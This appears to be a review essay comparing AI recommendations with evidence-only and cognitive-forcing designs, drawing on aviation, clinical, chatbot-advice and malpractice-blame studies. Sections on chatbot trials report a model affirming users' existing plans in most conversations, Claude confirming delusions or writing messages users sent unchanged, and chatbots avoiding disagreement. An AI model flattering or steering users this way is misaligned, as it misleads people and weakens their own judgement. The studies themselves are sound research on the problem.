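Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an easy answer, for example by asking them to answer before they see a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. Cognitive forcing differs from evidence-only support because people still get a recommendation, either later or on request.

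*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways of presenting an AI's recommendation in a study of 199 people. People either answered before seeing the recommendation and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Their task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. The simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

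When the AI was wrong, people chose the correct ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 27% if they used one of the forcing designs, compared with 49% if they had no AI. Forcing therefore undid a little under half of the damage from bad advice. Across all the questions, people gave correct full answers about as often with immediate advice (35%) as with forcing (33%), and about twice as often as they did alone (17%).

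People rated the difficulty of the task from 1 to 5. They found it considerably harder with no AI (an average of 3.66) than with immediate advice (2.86) or forcing (2.84). They found the forcing designs more complex to use, but delaying the advice did not make the task itself feel harder.

### Pilots choosing an airport

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional airline pilots, who had to decide in a flight simulator where to land after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination airport. Every pilot had a tablet with a table showing the weather, runways and remaining fuel for each nearby airport. Eight pilots had only this table. Another eight also got up to three recommended airports when the emergency began. A third group got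 no recommendations, but the system marked possible problems in yellow and red throughout the flight. The last group got these highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In the third scenario, Hamburg had closed and the system recommended Hanover, its usual alternative. The system didn't take traffic into account, and every other flight to Hamburg would be heading to Hanover too. Six of the eight pilots with only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, as did four of eight with only highlights, three of eight with both recommendations and highlights, and one of eight with the plain table. With groups this small, it is unsurprising that only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant.

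After the engine failure, pilots decided faster on average with highlights (by 99 seconds) or recommendations alone (by 85 seconds) than with the plain table. In the medical emergency, pilots with both highlights and recommendations were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pilots always keep a backup airport in mind, and those who had been watching the highlights already had a plan when the passenger fell ill. The recommendation confirmed their plan, while the other pilots had to check the recommendation from scratch.

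Kornowicz found the opposite, probably because the evidence served a different purpose. Pilots have to check fuel, weather and runways anyway, normally from several separate sources, so a system that collects this information saves them work. Thirty of the 32 pilots said this overview was the tablet's most useful feature, and the plain table provided it too. In the income task, all 20 facts were already on the screen, and the evidence was extra commentary to read.

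### Doctors in emergencies and in the clinic

Miller didn't design evaluative AI for emergencies, and a trauma study gives that limit some support. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presented 35 clinicians with simulated cases of badly injured children. They had 30 seconds after each spoken report to finish deciding on treatments, including whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They did some cases unaided, some with a display that summarised the child's information as it came in, and some with the same display plus a risk score and recommendations at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

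The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI. With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant improvement. The difference between the two kinds of AI support was not significant either, and neither slowed decisions.

The recommendations may have helped less than this suggests. Clinicians often gave their final answer while the report was still playing, before any recommendation had appeared. Those early answers were correct 64% of the time in cases that were going to end with a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases that weren't, although the displays were the same up to that point. Differences between the cases, or chance, could explain some of the advantage. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation in only 15 of 306 decisions.

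Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) studied a much slower kind of decision in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* Over 18 months, they watched developers and three Norwegian hospital clinicians try out a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The clinicians saw the system's risk score only after they had decided what to do, a form of cognitive forcing.

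A clinician named Hanne was slightly worried about an infant the system had given a 1% risk, and she asked to see what the rating was based on. The developers had expected questions about how the model worked. They then added a graph of the risk in each five-second stretch of video. When the system gave another infant an 8% risk, based mostly on the last 30 seconds of video, the clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist. They judged that, without other signs, it was probably a coincidence.

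The eighth infant, whom the clinicians considered low risk but the system rated at 76%, was the hardest test. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a formal assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch. This is the clearest example in these studies of evidence making experts reason more, and it was the score that prompted them. The study included only nine infants and did not report later diagnoses, so it can't show whether the extra reasoning led to better decisions.

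### Language models that build on a user's reasoning

Unlike a chart, a language model can respond to an argument that users write in their own words. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants built on a language model. Twenty-one people used both to adjust an investment portfolio for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old investor saving for about ten years. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy. ExtendAI asked users to write down what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with its comments inserted in bold.

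ExtendAI fitted people's own thinking better and led to slightly better portfolios. RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort. Preferences were evenly split overall and depended on people's personality, expertise and way of making decisions. This suggests a weakness in Prudence, Miller's example of a friend who comments only on options that you bring up. An investor who has never thought of buying bonds will not write about them, so the assistant will not comment on them.

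### More reasoning or more work

Better learning in the nutrition experiment and the repeated viewings in the Norwegian clinic are signs of real reasoning, but the income study suggests the opposite. Kornowicz asked its participants afterwards how they had made their decisions. Those with no AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person, such as age or education, while those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6. The evaluative AI group took ten seconds longer over each decision but apparently considered fewer facts, perhaps because they left some of the thinking to the software.

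In the experiment by Benk and Miller, giving people evidence without a recommendation had mixed results. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Those with evidence and no recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a bare recommendation, and were no more accurate. However, they required about as much evidence as a group with no AI, whereas recommendations lowered the amount people required. They also improved the most between the practice round and the test at telling real themes from false ones.

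People with no AI were strongly inclined to say that there was no theme, and recommendations reduced this tendency without removing it. Benk and Miller treat it as a success when people given evidence keep to the standard they would use without AI, but whether that is good depends on whether the standard is good. In medicine, a similar tendency would mean missed diagnoses.

Evidence added about fifteen seconds to each decision in Kornowicz's study, which would mean ten more minutes in a shift with forty decisions. Workload scores barely changed, but the participants made only four decisions and could lose only a bonus if they were wrong. Le and colleagues did not measure workload.

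People who enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more than others. In the nutrition experiment, those who scored high on it achieved 39% of the possible improvement after seeing explanations alone, compared with 26% for those who scored low. Cognitive forcing showed a similar pattern when the AI was wrong. It raised fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, which was not a significant change. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the people who gained most from forcing liked it less than immediate advice, while the others had no clear preference. Users' stated preferences are therefore a poor guide to which design helps them.

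### Recommending by other means

A tool can make one answer hard to resist without recommending it. In the follow-up to the house-price study, the evidence shown for one house all favoured a medium price and weighed strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

This problem is partly built into the weight of evidence. If the options are equally likely to begin with, the model would recommend the one with the highest total weight, so anyone who adds up the bars can work out the hidden recommendation. The evidence is also only as good as the model behind it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a skin cancer tool much like the one Miller imagined, and reports that a classifier based on its weights of evidence was about as accurate as an ordinary image classifier. That result is reassuring about the evidence, but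 it also means that a doctor who follows the bars will make many of the same mistakes as one who follows a recommendation.

Colour and order can also influence people's choices. In the Hamburg scenario, the system marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Pilots with the plain table hardly mentioned the runways, and seven of the eight chose Berlin. Only four of the eight pilots with highlights and no recommendations did so. Several pilots who saw the red marking found it hard to ignore, even though they knew the runways were safe. In the medical emergency, pilots tended to consider only the first airport in the table, which was the nearest one for those without recommendations. Sorting by distance is sensible when a passenger is having a heart attack, but it still depends on someone's judgement that distance matters most.

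Miller's design has a milder version of the same problem, because highlighting three diagnoses out of seven implies that the other four deserve less concern. Someone has to choose how unlikely a melanoma must be before the tool stops highlighting it. That choice resembles setting the confidence level below which a model defers, and the doctor is no more likely to know about it.

Designers can't avoid the problem of selecting evidence by showing all of it. *From Text to Trust* (Li, 2025) reports that giving people a language model's analysis of every feature of a case, alongside an AI recommendation, did not significantly improve their decisions. People relied on the AI more appropriately when an algorithm chose which analyses to show, using a model of how each one would affect their decision. Without the recommendation, the same method would meet the definition of evidence-only support, but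 the software would still be selecting evidence for its effect on what people decide.

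## The burden of choosing without a recommendation

The experiments on evidence-only support measured time or workload while people guessed house prices and strangers' incomes. Such tasks can show that a decision takes longer or feels harder, but their stakes are too low to cause distress, which is also part of cognitive burden. Medicine has much more evidence on distress, because some doctors and counsellors have been declining to recommend for decades.

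### The medical debate over recommending

For most of medical history, doctors decided what was best and patients went along. From about the 1970s, most Western countries moved towards letting patients make informed choices. Quill and Brody (1996), in *Physician recommendations and patient autonomy*, argued that this shift could go too far. In what they call the "independent choice" model, a doctor sets out the options and odds but gives no recommendation, for fear of influencing the patient too much. A man with early prostate cancer, for example, would hear how often surgery and radiotherapy work and how often each causes incontinence, and would then have to choose.

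Quill and Brody think this model confuses independence with autonomy. A choice is independent if nobody influences it, but a patient can listen to a doctor, argue, change their mind and still choose autonomously. The model also assumes that any influence the doctor has reduces the patient's freedom. In their alternative, "enhanced autonomy", doctor and patient exchange ideas and negotiate their differences openly, and the doctor may try to persuade the patient. The patient still decides, but draws on the doctor's experience as well as the medical facts. The man with prostate cancer would learn what a doctor who has seen hundreds of recoveries would do in his place.

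Making a recommendation and then negotiating it with the patient depends on the patient feeling able to disagree. A frightened patient may hear an opinion as an instruction, which is the main reason some doctors withhold theirs. Negotiating also takes time, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient may only be able to make the recommendation.

Genetic counselling provides the best case for not recommending. If both partners carry a gene for cystic fibrosis, each pregnancy has a one in four chance of producing a child with the disease. Counsellors traditionally explain the risk and the available tests but don't advise the couple whether to have children or continue a pregnancy. One reason is that the profession wanted to distance itself from eugenics, in which doctors and officials told people whether to reproduce. Another is that medical training doesn't qualify anyone to say whether that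 risk is acceptable, and the couple will raise the child.

Quill and Brody's objection is weaker here than for prostate surgery, because the counsellor's experience has less bearing on the choice. With prostate surgery, a doctor knows things about recovery that are hard to put into a table of odds. Whether withholding a recommendation respects autonomy therefore seems to depend on how much of the difficulty is about facts rather than values.

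### How people judge an adviser who won't recommend

In *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020) asked 127 physicians whether patients would find them more helpful for giving an opinion or for withholding it. The physicians split almost evenly. The 3,867 people in the paper's six experiments were much less divided. In the first experiment, 196 people imagined choosing between two medical procedures with different risks. They rated a doctor who recommended one as more helpful and more competent than a doctor who left the choice to them, and as no less ethical. In another experiment, people read about both kinds of doctor side by side and, 67.5% of the time, chose the one who gave a recommendation.

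A later experiment tested whether people simply disliked being left alone with the problem. Some of its 806 participants read about an adviser who also discussed similar cases and described what earlier clients had chosen. These are the average helpfulness ratings.

| | Without extra guidance | With extra guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 4.31 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation | 5.07 | 5.63 |

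A recommendation raised ratings whether or not the adviser also gave guidance, but an adviser who gave only guidance scored slightly higher than one who gave only a recommendation. Much of what people miss when an adviser declines to recommend may therefore be help with thinking, which an adviser can give without naming an option.

Participants imagined the decisions in every experiment except the last, in which 805 people chose between two real raffles. Participants had no overall preference for advisers who made a recommendation. Those who found the choice hard did prefer these advisers and paid them more, but among those who found it easy, the preference weakened and sometimes reversed.

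The raffle adviser was fictitious, and the researchers decided at random which raffle to recommend. The recommendation therefore contained no information about which raffle was better, yet people who were struggling to choose valued it. That may have been reasonable, since any recommendation can end the struggle when two options are about equally good. But their reaction shows that gratitude for a recommendation is not evidence that the recommended option was better.

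### Parents of dying newborns

The raffle was worth very little, whereas the stakes are extreme for parents whose newborn is dying in intensive care. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) compared 19 interviews with such parents, nine in the United States and ten in France. In every case the baby had died after a decision to limit life support. The American parents had made that decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it and assumed the parents' consent.

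The researchers contacted the parents two to three months after the death. The American parents generally expressed more grief, had more trouble coming to terms with what had happened, and often spoke of guilt. One mother, Sharon, felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and one of them, Nora, said that she had never blamed herself.

Both groups had mixed feelings about the arrangement they had. Most of the American parents seemed satisfied to have taken part in decisions about treatment, though they wished they had not had to make this one. Some French parents were relieved that the doctors had decided, while others resented being left out, and a few felt both. Parents in both countries wanted full information.

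Botti and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived causality. People feel worse about a terrible outcome if they see themselves as its cause, even when no better option existed. But French and American hospitals also differed in other ways. The French doctors gave less information about alternatives, partly to spare parents the uncertainty. The American parents dealt with medical teams that changed more often, so they may have had less support. Trust in doctors may also differ between the two countries. And the American parents had less control than they felt they had, because doctors often offered to withdraw treatment only when the baby was very likely to die anyway.

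To separate these explanations, the researchers ran three laboratory studies. In the first, 177 students at Cornell University imagined being the parent of a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage. Some had to choose whether to continue treatment, while others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw it, with or without an account of the alternative. Across the three studies, people who chose felt worse than people who had the same choice made for them. Random assignment rules out differences between hospitals and cultures as the cause of this result, but the participants only imagined a loss, so the studies are limited evidence of how people feel after a real one.

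The study compares making a decision with having someone else make it. A recommendation lies between the two, because it leaves the choice with the parents but gives them someone else's judgement to guide them. The study doesn't show how much of the American parents' guilt a clear recommendation would have relieved. One of them, Melissa, called the choice the hardest decision and said she "needed help", which suggests a recommendation might have relieved some.

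### Families in intensive care

For *Are Physicians' Recommendations to Limit Life Support Beneficial or Burdensome?* (2009), Douglas White and colleagues recruited 169 people who were making decisions for a critically ill relative or friend. Each watched two videos of a doctor discussing life support with a family, identical except that in one the doctor recommended limiting it. Ninety-five people (56%) preferred the version with the recommendation, 70 (42%) preferred the version without, and four found both equally acceptable.

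Some people expected a doctor's recommendation to spare the family regret later, while others expected it to cause regret. They also disagreed about whether it is a doctor's place to advise on a life-and-death decision. White and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask families whether they want a recommendation.

The participants were in this position themselves, so the result is more persuasive than one from people imagining it. But they were judging an actor in a film, and the study recorded their preferences without testing whether families coped better when those preferences were met. The doctor in the film also only recommended limiting life support, so some viewers may have objected to that advice rather than to hearing a recommendation.

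Kassirer and colleagues found a clearer preference for recommendations. Their participants chose between two equally reasonable treatments, whereas these families had to decide whether to prolong a life or let it end. Many people would welcome a doctor's opinion on the first choice but not on the second.

### How far the findings about doctors carry over

These studies are about patients and families, so they are most relevant to people who ask a chatbot about their own lives. They are much less relevant to a doctor whose software gives no score for pneumonia, because that doctor has medical training, makes such decisions every day and is not deciding for their own child.

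The findings about how people judge an adviser probably apply fairly well to chatbot users. Kassirer and colleagues found the same preference when the adviser was helping with a retirement plan, so it isn't specific to medicine. It seems to arise when someone faces a hard choice and knows less than their adviser. However, the experiments presented all the advisers as human, and people may not see a chatbot's not recommending an option as a sign of incompetence or unwillingness, as they might with a doctor.

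The relief that the French parents felt does not extend to chatbot users, because a chatbot has no authority to make the decision. Nora could say that a specialist had decided, but a user who ends a marriage on a chatbot's recommendation has still made the choice. The recommendation might ease the guilt a little, as a friend's would, but none of these studies tested that.

Quill and Brody's argument applies only partly to chatbots. A chatbot can exchange ideas with a user for longer than any doctor can. But it has not examined the patient, has only what the user types to go on, and usually receives no information about the outcome. Enhanced autonomy also requires an adviser who will openly disagree, and chatbots often avoid doing that.

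### A trial of personal advice from a chatbot

The largest test of a chatbot's personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British residents for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the advice and how they were feeling.

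| | Personal problem | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Reported following the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being just after the chat | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People followed advice about serious matters almost as readily as advice about small ones, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed it. People followed advice slightly more often when the model had their personal details (77.7% compared with 73.6%).

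People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who didn't, but the advice may not have caused the difference. People who followed a chatbot's suggestions about a hobby also reported better well-being than those who didn't, and the difference was, if anything, larger. People who are ready to make changes may both act on suggestions and start to feel better. Or the people most willing to tell researchers they followed the advice may also be the most willing to say they feel better.

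This trial does not show that withholding advice is harmless. The hobby chatbot gave advice too, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so every group received some. The groups also talked about different things, and discussing an illness can lower someone's mood whatever the chatbot replies.

Within the main group, the trial instructed some people's chatbots to give actionable advice and others' to give general advice, which was the closest it came to testing withholding. This made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice or to their well-being. But the instructions barely changed how many suggestions the chatbots made, so the comparison is weak evidence about a chatbot that makes none. In a proper test, everyone would discuss the same kinds of problem, but only half the people would receive a recommendation.

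### When people like advice that changes nothing

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that did include a group with no advice. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

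People rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups. The average was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The study could have missed an effect of a few pounds, and it provides only weak evidence that the AI had no effect at all.

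One reason may be that the AI mostly told people what they already thought, so those who believed they were getting an outside opinion were partly hearing their own. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model how much to donate, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it named an amount 64% of the time, and the average was £36.70.

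This may also help explain why so many people in the British trial said they had followed the advice. If a chatbot suggests what someone already planned to do, they can truthfully report following it. It can't be the whole explanation, because Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. People don't accept all advice, either. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

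### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of what happens when people hand their judgement to a chatbot in everyday use. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't match those values.

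The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, a user accepts Claude's verdict that their partner is toxic, or a user sends a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it. The researchers looked separately for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user coming back to say they regretted sending the message.

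The two columns on approval come from an additional sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These columns cover moderate as well as severe potential.

| Type | Severe potential | Signs it happened | Approval where there was potential | Approval where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
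| Borrowed value judgements | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions against own values | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

These rates are low, but they are averages over all uses of Claude, and about 40% of the conversations were about software. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment. The figures for signs of actual disempowerment are probably too low, because most people who regret sending a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

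The figures for disempowerment potential, on the other hand, may make the problem look larger than it is. A pattern of asking "what should I do" counts as moderate potential for action against one's values, even if the advice suits the user perfectly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone isn't necessarily disempowering. The classifier was also a Claude model, and its reported accuracy of over 95% includes ratings that were one level away from a human's on a four-level scale.

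The approval ratings are a reason not to use satisfaction to measure whether advice served someone. People liked conversations in which they handed over a decision, and only those who later showed signs of regret disliked them. People who had apparently come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know it was false. But the low ratings in the last column are less informative than they look because the researchers identified many of those cases by the user's complaints. Users who give ratings are also not typical of all users.

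It is equally risky to infer from people's unhappiness that withholding a recommendation has reduced their agency, because a person can make a choice for their own reasons and still suffer for it. Sharon felt terrible guilt, but she also said that what they had to do "was right for Charlie". The participants who marked down a doctor for not recommending were judging the doctor, and no one checked whether their choices fitted their values. To find out whether agency was reduced, researchers would have to ask people about their values beforehand and see whether the choice matched them, or ask months later whether they could still explain the choice in their own terms.

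Distress can damage a person's agency as well as accompany it. Bridget, a single American mother living on public aid, thought the doctors should have given her "enough time to overcome my fears". Her complaint about the conditions in which she had to decide is much better evidence of lost agency than grief is.

### People with no one else to ask

When a chatbot declines to recommend, people must rely on whatever other help they have. Suppose two people ask whether to quit a job that is making them ill, and the chatbot only lists the considerations. The first has savings, a doctor who knows their history and a sister who works in employment law, and can take the list to the sister. The second has a week to decide, no savings and nobody to call. For this person, the list may be the only advice they get, and it lacks the judgement they asked for.

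Many heavy chatbot users are closer to the second description. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations in which users showed at least moderate dependence on Claude. In about a quarter of these, the user's other support had collapsed, meaning that friends, family and professionals were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the rest had partial support, and a small share had strong support. The British trial can't show how withholding a recommendation would affect such people, because it tested only one conversation per person, with members of the general public.

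A bad recommendation would also be most dangerous for these users, because they have no other advisers likely to correct it. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual disempowerment were more common among vulnerable and dependent users. So the lack of other advisers strengthens the case for giving more help, but it doesn't clearly strengthen the case for naming an option. In an acute crisis, Sharma and colleagues say, a user's immediate safety should come before empowerment, and a chatbot that responded to suicidal thoughts with open questions about values could do serious harm.

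The experiments by Kassirer and colleagues suggest that guidance could replace much of what a recommendation provides. But guidance can also take effort to use. In the study by Cahyono and Subramanian, 61% of the replies from DeepSeek's model to people facing major decisions contained six or more questions, as did 51% of o4-mini's. A rested person may find six good questions more useful than an answer, but an exhausted person may give up after two.

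Some people who ask a chatbot for advice get neither a recommendation nor a clarifying question. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Baek, Lee and Shin, 2026) analysed 16,447 requests for advice from public collections of chatbot conversations. About one in six requests in the largest collection were long but vague, giving plenty of background without clearly stating what the person wanted. Chatbots answered these with shorter, vaguer replies and fewer concrete recommendations, and they didn't ask for clarification. The pattern held within every group of topics and at every length of request. Equally vague requests written in a different style did prompt clarifying questions.

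Baek and colleagues had only the conversations, so they can't say who wrote the long, vague requests or whether the style caused the poor replies. Someone overwhelmed by a decision could plausibly write this way, though. These people went without a recommendation because they couldn't yet say what they were asking, not because a developer had decided they should make up their own minds or because a confidence threshold had excluded their cases.

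## Who is blamed when no recommendation was given

A person whose decision goes badly may have to answer to a court, an employer or an angry family. In most studies of how people assign blame in such cases, researchers describe a doctor whose patient comes to harm and ask members of the public to judge the doctor as jurors would.

### Doctors who follow or reject an AI

In March 2020, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 1,356 American adults a story about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). The hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the dose harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

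In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so doctors' views matter there as jurors' views do in the United States.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
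|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, participants rated doctors 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose, whichever dose it was, and 0.68 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose, whatever the AI advised. Participants therefore cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI's advice than about whether the treatment was standard. By 2023, the two effects among Americans had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29. The second study worded its question slightly differently, which may explain part of the drop. Among German doctors, the AI's agreement mattered most for the unusual dose, which a doctor has the most need to justify.

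Whenever the doctor in the story accepted the AI's advice, it turned out to be wrong for the patient. Participants were thus fairly forgiving of doctors who followed bad advice, so the recommendation partly protected those doctors from blame.

The experiments can't show what happens to this protection when there is no recommendation, because the doctor received one in every version. Tobia and colleagues point out that their study doesn't address the liability of doctors without AI advice. If a doctor who gave the standard dose with no AI would have scored about 5.77, then the AI's agreement adds nothing and its disagreement hurts, so a doctor would be safer without a recommendation. If the same doctor would have scored about 4.55, then agreement protects the doctor, who loses that protection when there is no recommendation.

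### Comparisons with no AI

To choose between these possibilities, an experiment needs a group that reads about a doctor with no AI. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included one in a 2025 study of radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two cases. In one, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist misses an abnormality in a patient's chest, which turns out to be cancer. The table shows the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient, as given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

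| What jurors read | Brain bleed (652 people) | Cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and only 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, contradicting a correct AI raised the share of participants siding with the patient by 17 percentage points, while agreeing with a wrong one made no significant difference. These results suggest that an AI's advice exposes a radiologist to more blame than it prevents, so a radiologist might be better off without a recommendation. But each group had only about 130 people, so the comparison has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Agreeing with the AI could easily have given the radiologist moderate protection from blame that the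 study didn't detect.

Bernstein suspects that jurors think of AI as "magic", and their response to learning its error rates supports this. Once jurors knew that half of the AI's alarms were false, the penalty for ignoring an alarm disappeared in the brain bleed case, though most of it remained in the cancer case.

Older studies of decision aids, many of them simple checklists or scores, had different results. Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates to judge doctors whose patients did badly. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave real jurors a hypothetical lawsuit against an auditor who had failed to spot a problem in a company's accounts. The table compares each result with the result for a professional who used no aid.

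| Study | Followed wrong advice | Went against right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pezzo and Pezzo, doctors | Less fault | About the same |
| Lowe and colleagues, auditors with a reliable aid | Less responsibility | More responsibility |
| Lowe and colleagues, auditors with an unreliable aid | About the same | About the same |
| Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists | No clear difference | More often liable |

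A doctor without a recommendation loses protection and gains nothing if Pezzo and Pezzo are right, but mostly escapes a risk if Bernstein and colleagues are right. The results for auditors fall in between and suggest that losing a recommendation matters only if jurors would have trusted it. That makes sense, because following a tool that everybody knows is poor offers little protection.

A more realistic experiment found weaker effects. In *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) sent a filmed malpractice trial about appendicitis to a national sample of Americans. Whether the doctor had used a decision aid did not affect the verdict. But among jurors who found the doctor liable, those who saw the doctor defy the aid wanted a harsher punishment than those who saw the doctor follow it. An earlier summary of the experiment, *Does Decision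 Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), based on 655 jurors, however, reported more adverse verdicts in one situation, when the aid pointed to appendicitis and the doctor ignored it. Perhaps a full trial gives jurors so much else to consider, such as the patient's symptoms, that the aid usually matters less than it does in a story of a few paragraphs.

In another experiment by Pezzo and Pezzo, with 59 undergraduates, participants gave a doctor less credit for a correct diagnosis if the doctor had used an aid. A doctor who decides without a recommendation may therefore receive more of the praise as well as more of the blame.

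### Cover without a recommendation

A tool may protect a doctor from liability without recommending an action. *A Decision Aid May Offer Liability Protection for a Bad Obstetrical Outcome* (2018) reports mock trials of an obstetrician whose patient had previously had a caesarean. The patient chose to attempt a vaginal birth rather than have another caesarean, and it went badly. Potential jurors treated the obstetrician more favourably if the patient had used a decision aid, a tool that typically explains the options and their risks and leaves the choice open.

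This is the closest result to a test of evidence-only support. It suggests that a record of careful deliberation can replace some of the protection from blame that a recommendation provides. But the aid was for the patient, so it may have protected the obstetrician by making the choice look like the patient's. A tool that shows evidence only to the doctor would not have that effect.

Blame can also depend on how a doctor uses an AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found fault with the radiologist who looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist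 with no AI in the earlier experiment. Jurors seem to give credit for visible independent effort. When an AI defers, the doctor has to make an independent judgement, but may have no record of it unless the hospital asks for one.

### How blame moves with a decision

Having an AI hand over a decision differs from having no AI, because the message "the model defers to you" identifies a person as the one who decides. An experiment in economics suggests that being identified this way can by itself shift blame.

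In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students into groups of four to divide 20 points, which were worth money. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give players A and B 9 each and the other two 1 each. Player A could also hand the choice to player B, who could not refuse it. One of the other two could then spend a point to take away up to 7 points from anyone in the group, which Bartling and Fischbacher treat as a measure of blame. In a variation, player A could hand the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of picking the unfair split.

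| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A handed the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A handed the choice to the die, which picked it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

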